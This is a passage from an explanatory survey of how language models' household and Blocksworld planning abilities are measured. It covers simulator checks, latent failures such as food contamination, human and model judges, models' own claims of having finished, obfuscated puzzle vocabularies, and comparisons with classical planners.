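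| Wrong order | "Put the apple in the microwave" after opening it and shutting it again |

The program first checks that every name in the plan exists in the environment. Then, for each action in turn, it checks whether the object allows that action at all. If it does, the program checks whether the intended effect is already true, in which case the action is an extra step. Otherwise it checks the action's requirements. If one isn't met, the program looks through the earlier states and labels the error "wrong order" if the requirement was met at some earlier point, or "missing step" if it never was.

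The labels come from this procedure and are only a rough guide to what the model got wrong. For example, if a plan opens the microwave, shuts it and then tries to put the apple in, the label is "wrong order", but adding a second "open the microwave" step would fix the plan just as well.

The types of error also differ in how much harm they do. On VirtualHome's subgoal test, 92.0% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans ran and 24.6% contained an extra step, so some plans must have run despite the extra step. Missing steps are more serious, and they are more common on the longer BEHAVIOR tasks, where they affected 36% of GPT-4o's action sequences. Steps in the wrong order affected 9%, and impossible actions and invented names affected 1% each.

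A stricter simulator finds more errors in a plan. VirtualHome lets an agent wash something without holding a cleaning tool, while BEHAVIOR requires the tool. A plan that leaves out picking up the tool can therefore run in VirtualHome but have a missing step in BEHAVIOR.

### Plans that run and still fail

The complete plan for the apple would still get full marks without the step that closes the fridge for the last time. Every remaining step would run, and all three goal conditions would hold. None of the conditions covers the fridge door, so the score would not reflect that leaving it open spoils the food.

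In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) define a latent failure as an error that breaks no rule when it happens but does damage later. Their main example is a robot that cuts raw chicken, then uses the unwashed board for salad vegetables. Immediate failures, such as trying to chop without holding a knife, are errors that a simulator detects at once. Some latent failures can be fixed later, such as forgetting to salt a soup, but others are irreversible, such as contaminating a salad with bacteria.

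SIMMER consists of 100 cooking tasks based on recipes from the how-to websites wikiHow and Instructables, averaging 26.6 actions each. Its simulated kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects and tracks things that most household simulators leave out, such as contamination. If raw meat touches a surface, the surface becomes contaminated, and so does any other food that touches it. The simulator runs each plan step by step and records immediate failures. After the last step, it checks the kitchen for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances left on.

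Lu and colleagues tested six models in March 2026. Each model wrote one complete plan per task, so the figures are both counts and percentages:

| Model | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Irreversible failure | No failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 32 | 20 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 52 | 45 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 48 | 36 | 1 |
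| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 46 | 34 | 1 |

The table also shows that an executability check would pass many plans that lead to a failure later. GPT-5.4 wrote 26 plans without an immediate failure, but 13 of them still ended with contaminated food, a stove left on or something similar. The same was true of 17 of Gemini 3 Flash's 34 plans without an immediate failure.

Feedback from the simulator doesn't prevent latent failures. When GPT-5.4 used ReAct, planning step by step and receiving the state of the kitchen after each action, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The share of plans without any failure fell from 13% to 10%. The simulator reports an error when the robot reaches for a second object with its hand full, but not when it reuses a dirty board. The extra actions during replanning also created more chances to spread contamination.

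Scores were much higher with a longer prompt that told the model to predict the effect of each action before writing it down and to check for hazards. With it, 54% of GPT-5.4's plans and 52% of Claude Opus 4.6's had no failure. But Lu and colleagues also raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high for this test and switched on Claude's extended thinking, so they can't credit the gain to the prompt alone. The prompt also names some of the hazards that the program looks for, including raw meat and vegetables on the same board. The models with low scores in the table had little time to reason and no warning about hazards.

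### People and models as judges

A program can check only what its simulator represents. When a plan is written in free text, or is meant for a real kitchen with no simulator, researchers need a judge that can understand written language.

Human raters can notice a dirty cutting board without a programmed rule for it. They can also approve plans that no robot could run, as they did with plans from GPT-3 in 2022, because people fill in missing steps such as "open the fridge" without noticing. Raters may also disagree. In *Making VLMs More Robot-Friendly* (2025), three people chose the better plan in each of 30 pairs of robot plans. All three agreed on the overall winner in 27% of pairs. If they could answer only "A" or "B", three people guessing at random would all agree 25% of the time. The raters agreed more often on narrower questions, such as which plan covered more of the task (60%) and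 which had the better order (43%).

Language models are much cheaper judges than people. In the same test, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges about as well as they agreed with each other, but they agreed so little that this is weak evidence in its favor. *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of planning under changing constraints, had three model judges score plans on eight qualities and compared their average with a human score. The two scores matched exactly in at least 60% of cases on every quality except physical plausibility and effectiveness, the two that matter most for a robot. The model judges agreed closely with one another on all eight, so adding more judges of the same kind would not have revealed the mismatch.

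Model judges can also be too lenient. *iOSWorld* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that operate phones, so its tasks aren't physical, but its graders face a similar problem. A model that judged each step separately gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from people. It passed 188 criteria that people had failed, while a model that judged the whole run passed 79 such criteria. A judge that sees one step at a time is unlikely to notice when a later step undoes an earlier one.

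Where a simulator exists, its checks should decide whether a task succeeded, since they apply the same rule to every model. Judges are useful for what those checks miss, such as whether the kitchen is safe afterwards. Anyone who uses a model as judge should first compare its ratings with those of several people on a sample of the same plans, and report the agreement for each question separately. It also helps to hide which model wrote each plan and show the plans in random order, as *Making VLMs More Robot-Friendly* did for its human raters.

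### The model's own claim to have finished

A closed-loop planner has to decide when to stop, and it usually does so by returning "done". This can't count as evidence of success, because a model that always returned "done" would score 100%. The planner can also be wrong, and Lyu and colleagues found that their agents had difficulty judging when a task was complete. Their benchmark records the agent's "done", but a separate program that the agent can't see decides whether the task succeeded. The agent never receives the verdict. If it did, it could keep trying until the program accepted the result, and the score would no longer show whether it can tell when a task is complete.

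The claim is still worth scoring separately, because a robot that works alone has to know when to stop. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, do this with two scores for each task:

W = 1 if the goal holds when the episode ends, otherwise 0

B = 1 if W = 1 and the model ended the episode with a correct report, otherwise 0

Two of the models tested, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. When scoring also required a correct report, they scored 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B often reached the goal and then kept going until it ran out of steps.

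## Comparing models on household tasks given as text

Much of the evidence on GPT-4's planning ability comes from tests without a camera or robot. The model reads an instruction in English and returns steps as text, and a simulator carries out every valid step successfully. Tasks can therefore fail because of the plan or the benchmark, but not because of mechanical errors such as a slipping gripper.

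### GPT-4 and GPT-3 in LoTa-Bench

*LoTa-Bench* (ICLR 2024) has 208 tasks from ALFRED and 100 from VirtualHome. The ALFRED tasks include heating a mug and putting vegetables in the fridge. Crowd workers wrote the instructions for the VirtualHome tasks, which include setting the table and loading the dishwasher. In both sets the robot has the location of every object. *LoTa-Bench* leaves out ALFRED tasks that involve two objects of the same kind, because its planner can't tell such objects apart.

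| Model | ALFRED, tasks completed | VirtualHome, average share of subgoals achieved | How the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 21.36% | 40.82% | One skill at a time, with invalid names blocked |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.58% | 28.82% | Whole plan as free text, with the skill list in the prompt |
| GPT-4 | 40.38% | 34.17% | Whole plan as free text, with the skill list in the prompt |

The ALFRED column gives the task success rate. The VirtualHome column gives average partial credit, so the 34.17% given earlier for GPT-4 is not the share of tasks it completed.

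The difference in how GPT-3 and GPT-4 answered could have favored either model. GPT-3 could choose only valid steps, while any step GPT-4 wrote failed if it wasn't on the list of 214 ALFRED skills. But GPT-4's prompt included that full list, while GPT-3's contained only a few solved tasks. Neither model received feedback on whether its steps had worked, so choosing one step at a time gave GPT-3 no information about the kitchen.

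GPT-3.5 Turbo is the fairer comparison because it had the same set-up as GPT-4. GPT-4 completed almost four times as many ALFRED tasks and scored about five points higher on VirtualHome. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored below the older GPT-3 on both sets of tasks, perhaps because the chat set-up lowered its scores, or simply because it was a weaker planner.

GPT-4's ALFRED score equals 84 of 208 tasks, and GPT-3's equals 44 of 206. Chance would almost never produce so wide a gap, and GPT-4 was probably at a disadvantage because its invalid steps could not be blocked, so its lead on ALFRED is likely to be real. GPT-3's lead on VirtualHome is much weaker evidence, because it is less than seven points on 100 tasks and each average could have a standard error of nearly five points. The difference in set-up could also explain that lead.

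Some VirtualHome goals may be wrong as well. In one sample task in the paper, the instruction asks for a cupcake and an apple, but the goal is juice and an apple on the coffee table. If the test set contains such mismatches, a model that follows the instruction exactly gets half the credit on a task like this one.

The researchers sorted GPT-3's 162 failures on ALFRED by cause:

| Cause | Example | Failures |
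|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Takes a pan instead of a pot | 51 |
| Wrong action | Picks up a tomato that it should slice | 46 |
| No view of the scene | Reaches for something in a closed drawer | 21 |
| Faulty instruction | The instruction has "glass" where it means a cup | 19 |
| Physical misjudgment | Puts an object on a table that is already full | 15 |
| Misunderstood instruction | Confuses a desk lamp with a floor lamp | 10 |

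Wrong objects and wrong actions, which are mistakes in the plan itself, make up 60% of GPT-3's failures. Excluding the 19 tasks with faulty instructions would raise its success rate only to 23.5%. The breakdown covers only GPT-3, so it doesn't show which of these mistakes GPT-4 avoided. Reading the full list of skills may have helped GPT-4 choose the right object.

### Eighteen models on four abilities

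*Embodied Agent Interface* allows a broader comparison, because 18 models from several companies took the same tests. They worked on 338 VirtualHome instructions, for which a correct plan has about 9 steps on average, and 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, for which it has about 15. The original GPT-4 was not among the 18, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were. All columns except the last refer to BEHAVIOR, and all scores are percentages:

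| Model | Goal interpretation | Subgoal decomposition | Action sequencing | Transition modeling (F1 / planning success) | BEHAVIOR average | VirtualHome average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.4 | 24.0 | 16.0 | 42.1 / 41.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.2 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.2 / 46.0 | 49.6 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 60.9 / 67.0 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.7 | 39.0 | 60.0 | 67.9 / 82.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
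| o1-preview | 81.6 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 69.5 / 89.0 | 74.9 | 64.4 |

The four stronger models are close on goal interpretation, with scores between 77% and 83%. They differ far more on action sequencing, where the score is the share of plans that reach the goal. GPT-4 Turbo scored 38%, while o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 81%. The models received the correct goal conditions for this test, so the gap can't come from misreading the instruction.

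Some models ranked differently on BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome. Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first on VirtualHome but came tenth on BEHAVIOR. The leader on BEHAVIOR, o1-preview, came third on VirtualHome, partly because of its formatting. In VirtualHome's action sequencing test, 6.6% of its answers could not be parsed and 11.5% contained an invented name, compared with 1.0% and 2.0% for GPT-4o. A better prompt or a constrained output format might fix such errors, so they matter less when choosing a planner than errors in the choice or order of steps.

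### Missing steps and inflated goals

Missing steps, the most common serious error, affected 36% of GPT-4o's BEHAVIOR plans, compared with 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 6% of o1-preview's. Its lower rate of missing steps accounts for most of o1-preview's advantage. Its plans ran to the end 91% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o's.

In goal interpretation, models often listed intermediate states as goals, such as the open freezer in the task of drinking water. On VirtualHome, GPT-4o found 59.1% of the true goal conditions, but only 26.4% of the conditions it listed were correct. This can cause problems when a system passes the list to a conventional planner, because if the list includes "the freezer is open", the planner will make sure the freezer is open at the end.

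Models did much better on BEHAVIOR, where 76.5% of GPT-4o's conditions were true. VirtualHome includes vague tasks such as "work", which could reasonably end in many different states, so a low score there partly reflects disagreement with the people who wrote the answer key.

### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the tendency of writers to leave out what everybody knows, such as the plate under the chicken when a meal is served. A model that learns from such text can leave out the same things. When the task was cleaning sneakers, all 18 models in *Embodied Agent Interface* left out that the shoes should end up on the floor.

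The same habit affects what models write about actions. A robot must be holding a toothbrush before it can brush teeth with it, but few people would write that down. VirtualHome's transition modeling test scored relations such as "holding" separately. GPT-4o's F1 score for them was 7.5%, and the best of the seven models in the detailed results, o1-preview, reached 11.8%.

A missing step usually stops the robot, so somebody notices it. Reporting bias in a goal can be harder to detect, because the robot may complete every step on the list and still leave the chicken on the bare table. A user can prevent some of these errors by stating the convention in the prompt, for example that cooked food always goes on a plate. But the user has to think of such conventions first, and people tend to forget to mention them.

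### A small model that matched GPT-4

In *ET-Plan-Bench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with a version of LLaMA 2 that they had trained further on household tasks. This version is small for a language model, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They tested both models in VirtualHome on tasks where the robot first has to find the objects.

| Task | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B |
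|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 79.26% | 80.58% |
| Find an object in a stated place, such as a box on a wall shelf | 62.61% | 64.09% |
| Find an object and put it somewhere | 73.76% | 74.33% |
| The same, with objects in stated places | 49.65% | 50.35% |
| Find several objects and put them somewhere | 56.73% | 55.05% |

In ten homes that were not in its training data, the small model, LLaMA, scored higher than GPT-4 on 14 of the 17 kinds of task, mostly by one to three points. In a second simulator, Habitat, the two were again nearly level, with GPT-4 at 72.2% and LLaMA at 71.9%.

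In this benchmark, however, a fixed program runs the search and asks the model short questions, so the model never writes a complete plan. To find a fork, for example, the program first asks the model to rank the rooms. The robot walks to the top-ranked room, turns in a full circle and gets a list of the objects in view. If there is no fork among them, the program asks which piece of furniture to search next. Once the robot has found the fork, the program handles picking it up and putting it down. The scores therefore reflect how well a model guesses where things are kept, and are weak evidence about whether it could order the thirteen steps of the apple task.

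Other results in the same study support this. Llama 3 70B, an open model without the extra training, found objects in 77.39% of tasks, almost as many as GPT-4. On tasks with stated places, it scored 66.06%, slightly higher than GPT-4. The benchmark barely separates models above a certain level, so a tie with GPT-4 means less than it would on a harder test.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the small model's narrow lead to persistence. LLaMA nearly always named another piece of furniture to search, while GPT-4 sometimes answered that nothing in view was worth searching. The researchers produced the 5,457 questions and answers in the training data with GPT-4's help, so the small model had learned partly from the model it was compared with. The result is useful for someone who wants a planner that needs little compute to run on a robot, but it doesn't show that a small model is as good as GPT-4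 at planning in general.

*LoTa-Bench* shows that such training can improve a model on one set of tasks and make it worse on others. Training a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters on ALFRED tasks raised its success rate on ALFRED from 13.66% to 60.08%, well above GPT-4's 40.38%. But the same kind of training lowered the score on the VirtualHome tasks from 32.22% to 10.38%.

### Choosing from thousands of actions

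A list of 214 skills fits into a prompt, but a household robot may eventually have many more. *Open Grounded Planning* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested planning with action lists of different sizes, including lists too long to show to a model. It used 500 VirtualHome tasks with 47,522 possible actions, 164 SayCan tasks with 97 possible actions, and wikiHow how-to articles with more than 20,000 actions per topic on average.

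A search program first retrieves a few actions close in meaning to the task or to a draft plan, and the model must build its plan from these actions alone. A plan counts as executable if all its steps are on the list, a weaker requirement than running in a simulator. ChatGPT then compares each executable plan with a reference plan and picks the better one. The share of wins is called "quality", and the pass rate is the share of plans that are executable multiplied by quality. A model whose plans were exactly as good as the reference plans would win about half the comparisons, so its pass rate would be about 50%.

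On the VirtualHome tasks, GPT-3.5's results depended heavily on how it searched the list:

| Method | Executability | Quality | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search once, using the name of the task | 97.4% | 27.2% | 26.5% |
| Choose one step at a time | 79.0% | 38.7% | 30.6% |
| Choose one step at a time, and go back at dead ends | 100.0% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Draft a plan, then search for each of its steps | 67.0% | 56.1% | 37.6% |
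| Draft a plan, then rewrite it repeatedly with listed actions | 97.0% | 48.5% | 47.0% |

With the last method, a LLaMA 2 7B that the researchers had trained on good plans written by GPT-3.5 for wikiHow tasks reached 46.8%, level with GPT-3.5. Vicuna, a model of the same size without this training, reached 16.0%. LLaMA had not trained on any robot tasks, so some of what it learned from wikiHow carried over.

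Guo and colleagues did not test GPT-4, so their benchmark gives no direct evidence about it. It does show how much the harness can affect a score, since the choice of method changed GPT-3.5's score by 20 points, as much as GPT-4's lead over GPT-3 on ALFRED. The pass rates also depend on ChatGPT's judgment. In a check on 200 cases, its verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.81 with people's, which is good agreement but leaves room for error on individual plans.

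### The 2025 challenge and later models

In 2025 the makers of the Embodied Agent Interface turned it into a competition, which Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge*, describe. It attracted 58 teams. They could develop their systems on public tasks with the official scoring program, and the organizers then tested them on hidden tasks, including six newly written scenarios. Four teams won prizes, and the organizers added Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of 2025, without any tuning for comparison. The scores are averages over the four abilities, in percent:

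| Team or model | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxisTilted2 | 81.7 | 98.5 | Small models trained on answers that had passed the official scorer |
| SingaX | 81.4 | 87.3 | Rules in the prompt that GPT-5 derived from past errors, then the best answer from several models |
| nju-lamda12 | 76.4 | 86.3 | Trying a plan out, reading the errors and trying again |
| CtrlAct | 72.4 | 90.4 | Language rules in the prompt, then the best of many answers |
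| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2 | 73.4 | None |

AxisTilted2 had a larger model, such as GPT-5 mini, write an answer and ran the official scorer on it. If the scorer found errors, the team sent them back to the model for correction, up to eight times. The team then trained small open models on the corrected answers. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters was enough for BEHAVIOR, where 98% of the winning team's action sequences reached the goal. A model that small can't have much general ability to plan. It had learned the rules of this simulator, such as which actions require an open door or a free hand.

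SingaX got a similar benefit without any training. One of its rules told the model to open anything closed before interacting with it, which addresses the missing steps that held GPT-4o back. Bao and colleagues conclude that the strongest general models fail because they omit steps that people leave unsaid but simulators require, not because they lack knowledge of households. The success of such simple rules supports this explanation, at least for BEHAVIOR.

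VirtualHome remained harder, mostly because of goal interpretation, on which AxisTilted2 scored 99.6% in BEHAVIOR but 65.4% in VirtualHome. CtrlAct found that many errors came from ambiguous language. "Wash clothes", for example, doesn't necessarily mean that the clothes must be clean at the end. A system has to learn how the benchmark's annotators resolved such cases. Lei and Liang (2026), in *Generate-then-Rank*, therefore train a model on the benchmark's output conventions and then teach it to choose among its own candidate answers. This method beat plain prompting and step-by-step reasoning prompts, but part of the improvement is closer agreement with one set of annotators.

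The Gemini row is the most informative for someone who wants to use a general model without tuning it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the goal with 72% of its BEHAVIOR action sequences, compared with 47% for GPT-4o a year earlier. The test tasks were not all the same, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Gemini's overall BEHAVIOR score was about the same as o1-preview's. These results include no models released after 2025. The Embodied Agent Interface team announced a second competition for the CVPR conference in 2026, again with 338 VirtualHome and 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, but a tuned system has already scored 98.5%, so the test can no longer separate the best systems on BEHAVIOR. Most plans by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 still failed on SIMMER's cooking tasks, which leave more room to compare current models.

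Researchers have also continued to use the VirtualHome instructions from LoTa-Bench. *STEP Planner* (2025), which breaks a task into a tree of smaller and smaller subgoals, reported gains over its baselines of 34% in whole-task success and 25% in subgoal success. The gain was larger for whole tasks, so the method seems to help most with finishing tasks already begun.

A high text score on BEHAVIOR is little evidence that a model can control a robot. In the text competition, the simulator carries out every valid action successfully, and the model receives a complete list of objects and their relations. In another 2025 competition, which used BEHAVIOR tasks with full physical simulation, a system had to move the robot's body itself. *Openpi Comet* (2025), the report of the team that came a close second, gives a validation score of 0.345 out of 1.

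### Best of its time, or good at the task?

GPT-4 has a fair claim to being a strong planner relative to other models in 2023. Its ALFRED score was nearly twice that of the next best model in the main LoTa-Bench comparison, and it clearly beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in the same set-up. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, also from OpenAI, was the only other model tested in that set-up. The evidence is therefore stronger that GPT-4 beat OpenAI's earlier models on ALFRED than that it was the best planner available.

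By 2024, the claim that GPT-4 is a strong planner no longer held. In the Embodied Agent Interface comparison of 18 models, GPT-4 Turbo ranked ninth on BEHAVIOR and eighth on VirtualHome, while GPT-4o ranked fourth on both. The gap between GPT-4o and the third-placed model could be due to chance, but o1-preview's 15-point lead on BEHAVIOR was too large to be chance.

Whether GPT-4 completed most of its tasks depended on how long the plans were. With the correct goal conditions supplied, GPT-4 Turbo completed 60.0% of the VirtualHome tasks and GPT-4o 71.5%. On BEHAVIOR, where plans are longer and the rules stricter, they completed 38% and 47%. Four of the 18 models completed more than half of the BEHAVIOR tasks: o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and Claude 3 Opus. The original GPT-4 had to work from the instruction itself and failed about six in ten ALFRED tasks, even though the simulator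 located every object and never dropped one.

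## Checking whether the model plans or recalls

GPT-4 completed about four in ten ALFRED tasks, but correct household plans may not show that it can plan. People have written a lot about taking food out of fridges and heating it, so a model may produce the right steps because they usually appear together in text. This is the strongest objection to calling GPT-4 a planner. To test it, researchers need problems that can be solved from stated rules, and a way to reword them so that familiar phrases no longer help.

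### One puzzle in two vocabularies

Blocksworld is a long-standing test problem in planning research. A hand builds stacks of blocks using four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it from the block below. The hand can hold only one block at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. The hand can take only clear blocks and can stack only onto clear blocks.

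Suppose the blue block is on the orange block, and the red block is next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with red at the bottom, blue in the middle and orange on top. The shortest plan has four steps: unstack blue from orange, stack blue on red, pick up orange, and stack orange on blue. Someone who first puts blue on the table and stacks orange on it has to take them apart again to get blue onto red. When the puzzle is hard, it is because achieving one part of the goal can get in the way of another.

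Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave models such puzzles in ordinary English and again with every action and relation renamed. In their vocabulary, with red as object a, blue as b and orange as c, the example becomes:

| | Plain wording | Obfuscated wording |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange | Object b craves object c |
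| | Red and blue are clear | Province object a, province object b |
| | Red and orange are on the table | Planet object a, planet object c |
| | The hand is empty | Harmony |
| Goal | Blue is on red, orange is on blue | Object b craves object a, object c craves object b |
| Plan | Unstack blue from orange | Feast object b from object c |
| | Stack blue on red | Overcome object b from object a |
| | Pick up orange | Attack object c |
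| | Stack orange on blue | Overcome object c from object b |

The prompt also gives the rules in the new words. For example, you can attack an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of it and "harmony" holds. A patient person could solve the puzzle by tracking which facts are true. In another version, random strings replace the words, so "attack" becomes "1jpkithdyjmlikck". Obfuscated problems like these date from 1998, when Drew McDermott introduced them at the International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs didn't depend on a particular domain.

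### GPT-4 on 600 problems

The puzzles belong to PlanBench, a set of planning tests that the same research group began in 2022. Its main Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps. GPT-4 wrote one plan for each, and a program called VAL checked each plan by applying the rules step by step. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 600. PDDL is a formal language for describing planning problems.

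| Prompt | Plain words | Unrelated words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no solved example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, one example that lists the facts after every step | 214 | 54 | Not tested |
| PDDL, no solved example | 106 | 3 | Not tested |
| PDDL, one solved example | 75 | 17 | Not tested |

GPT-4 solved 35% of the problems in plain English without an example, and almost none in the obfuscated versions. GPT-3.5 solved 8 problems in plain English without an example and none in the obfuscated versions. Some reports give GPT-4's score as 34% or 36% because they use one of the other English prompts, and differences that small could easily be chance. The figure of about 12% in the paper's abstract is an average over several domains, not a Blocksworld score.

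Valmeekam and colleagues also gave 50 people one randomly chosen problem each, with the same rules and a solved example. Valid plans came from 39 people (78%), and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although nobody had asked for that. The other 11 people all included a step that the rules forbid. With 50 participants, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so people were clearly better than GPT-4, which solved 34% with the same kind of prompt. But the participants saw only the plain wording, and their score would probably have fallen too if the actions had been given names like "feast" and "overcome".

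### The argument from pattern matching

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's successes are probably due to pattern matching and not to reasoning. Their argument has three premises:

1. The plain and obfuscated problems have the same logic, so any correct plan for one translates into a correct plan for the other.
2. A system that works out its plans from the stated rules would do about equally well on both.
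3. GPT-4 did far worse on the obfuscated problems.

GPT-4 must therefore have relied on what it had learned about words such as "stack" and "on top of" for most of its plain-English plans, rather than working them out from the rules.

The first premise is true by construction, and the third is a measurement. The second is open to doubt, because a system that can reason from rules may still make more mistakes when the words are strange. If that were GPT-4's only problem, a dictionary should help. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave GPT-4 the translation from the obfuscated words back to the ordinary ones, and it still solved only 10% of the problems. GPT-4 can solve about a third of them in plain English, so it evidently couldn't combine translating the problem, solving it, and translating the answer back.

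The result was similar when GPT-4 received feedback. In the 2023 study, it got up to 15 chances to correct its wrong plans, with VAL identifying the errors. It eventually solved 41 of 50 plain problems but only 5 of 50 obfuscated ones.

These results are good evidence that GPT-4 depended heavily on familiar words. They are weaker evidence that it could not follow rules at all, since it solved 54 obfuscated problems when the example showed how to keep track of the facts. It may have solved some of them by copying the example. In one published prompt, the solved example and the correct answer to the new problem use the same four actions in the same order, with different objects. A model could solve that problem by swapping the letters, although GPT-4 failed it.

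### What changed with reasoning models

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati also ran o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, on the same 600 problems, without solved examples:

| Model | Plain words | Unrelated words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 (35%) | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |
| o1-preview | 587 (97.8%) | 317 (52.8%) | 224 (37.3%) |
| Fast Downward, a classical planning program | 600 (100%) | 600 (100%) | 600 (100%) |

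The large drop shows o1-preview also benefits from familiar words. But pattern matching on words doesn't easily explain the 224 problems it solved with random strings, so the objection applies much less to it than to GPT-4.

Chat models without such training had hardly improved. Llama 3.1 405B solved 376 problems in plain English, the most of the ten models tested, and 5 in the obfuscated version. GPT-4 still had the highest obfuscated score of any chat model, solving 26 problems when given a solved example.

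Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati also tested o1-preview on 110 larger problems in plain words, with 6 to 20 blocks and at least 20 steps, and it solved only 23.6%. They made another 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. o1-preview recognized 27 of these and wrote a full plan for 54. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward needed about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

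### Frontier models and classical planners

Since then, the best models have caught up with classical planning programs on harder tests. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared the two on 360 new problems, 45 from each of eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, elevator control, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked the plans. The paper was first posted in November 2025, and the figures here come from its second version, of 15 May 2026.

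| System | Standard wording | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the classical programs in standard wording, and almost as many as the best of them when the problems used random strings. It solved 44 of 45 sandwich problems, compared with 31 for the best classical program, but only 16 of 45 planetary rover problems, compared with 34. The classical programs were limited to 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem and might have solved more with higher limits, but they used far less computing power than the language models.

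Plan length also matters for a robot, since every extra step takes time. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's Blocksworld plans were close to the shortest possible, and its performance stayed high on obfuscated problems.

The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date, at least for problems with complete written rules. The objection to GPT-4 still stands. This comparison did not include the original GPT-4, but the later GPT-4.1 solved only 20 of the 360 problems in standard wording and none in the random-string version.

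### When the model recognizes the puzzle

Test-set contamination means that a model's training data included the test problems or close copies of them. Replacing the words in the problems protects against this only while the new words are secret. Researchers have written about the "attack" and "feast" version of Blocksworld since 2022, so later models may have learned it. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati therefore tested o1-preview with new random strings. They also changed the prompt format, so contamination may explain only part of the difference between o1-preview's scores of 52.8% and 37.3%.

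Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 300 four-block puzzles in 15 vocabularies. It solved 96% of the puzzles in plain words. With obfuscated words, it scored between 5% and 47%, depending on the vocabulary. It did worst when the new words were related to one another, such as "plant" and "harvest", and better when they were unrelated. With the random strings, it recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated it back, using about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. A comparison that uses only one vocabulary could therefore make the same model look very weak or fairly capable.

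The same study found evidence that long reasoning does more than retrieve a stored answer. As QwQ-32B worked on a puzzle, its internal representation of "attack" and those of the words for picking up a block in other vocabularies became more alike. When Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted representations from late in successful attempts into the early stages of new ones, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. The model had apparently inferred some of the words' meanings in the puzzle, which helped it find the solution.

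Gemini 3.1 Pro also regularly recognized four of the eight domains in its reasoning despite the random strings, including Blocksworld, but never the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its high score, because with random strings it solved seven fewer problems in the domains it recognized and seven fewer in those it didn't.

### Finding a path across a grid

Path planning also requires a model to keep track of a changing situation. Aghzal, Plaku and Yao (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be Good Path Planners?*, gave GPT-4 a written description of a 6×6 grid with one to five obstacles and asked for a list of moves to a goal. Given only solved examples, GPT-4 succeeded in 50% to 54% of cases. This rose to 76% when the examples stated the new position after each move, and to 96% when GPT-4 also reasoned as it went, received its position and a warning before it hit an obstacle,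 and could revise its route. As with the obfuscated blocks, most of the improvement came from writing down the current position.

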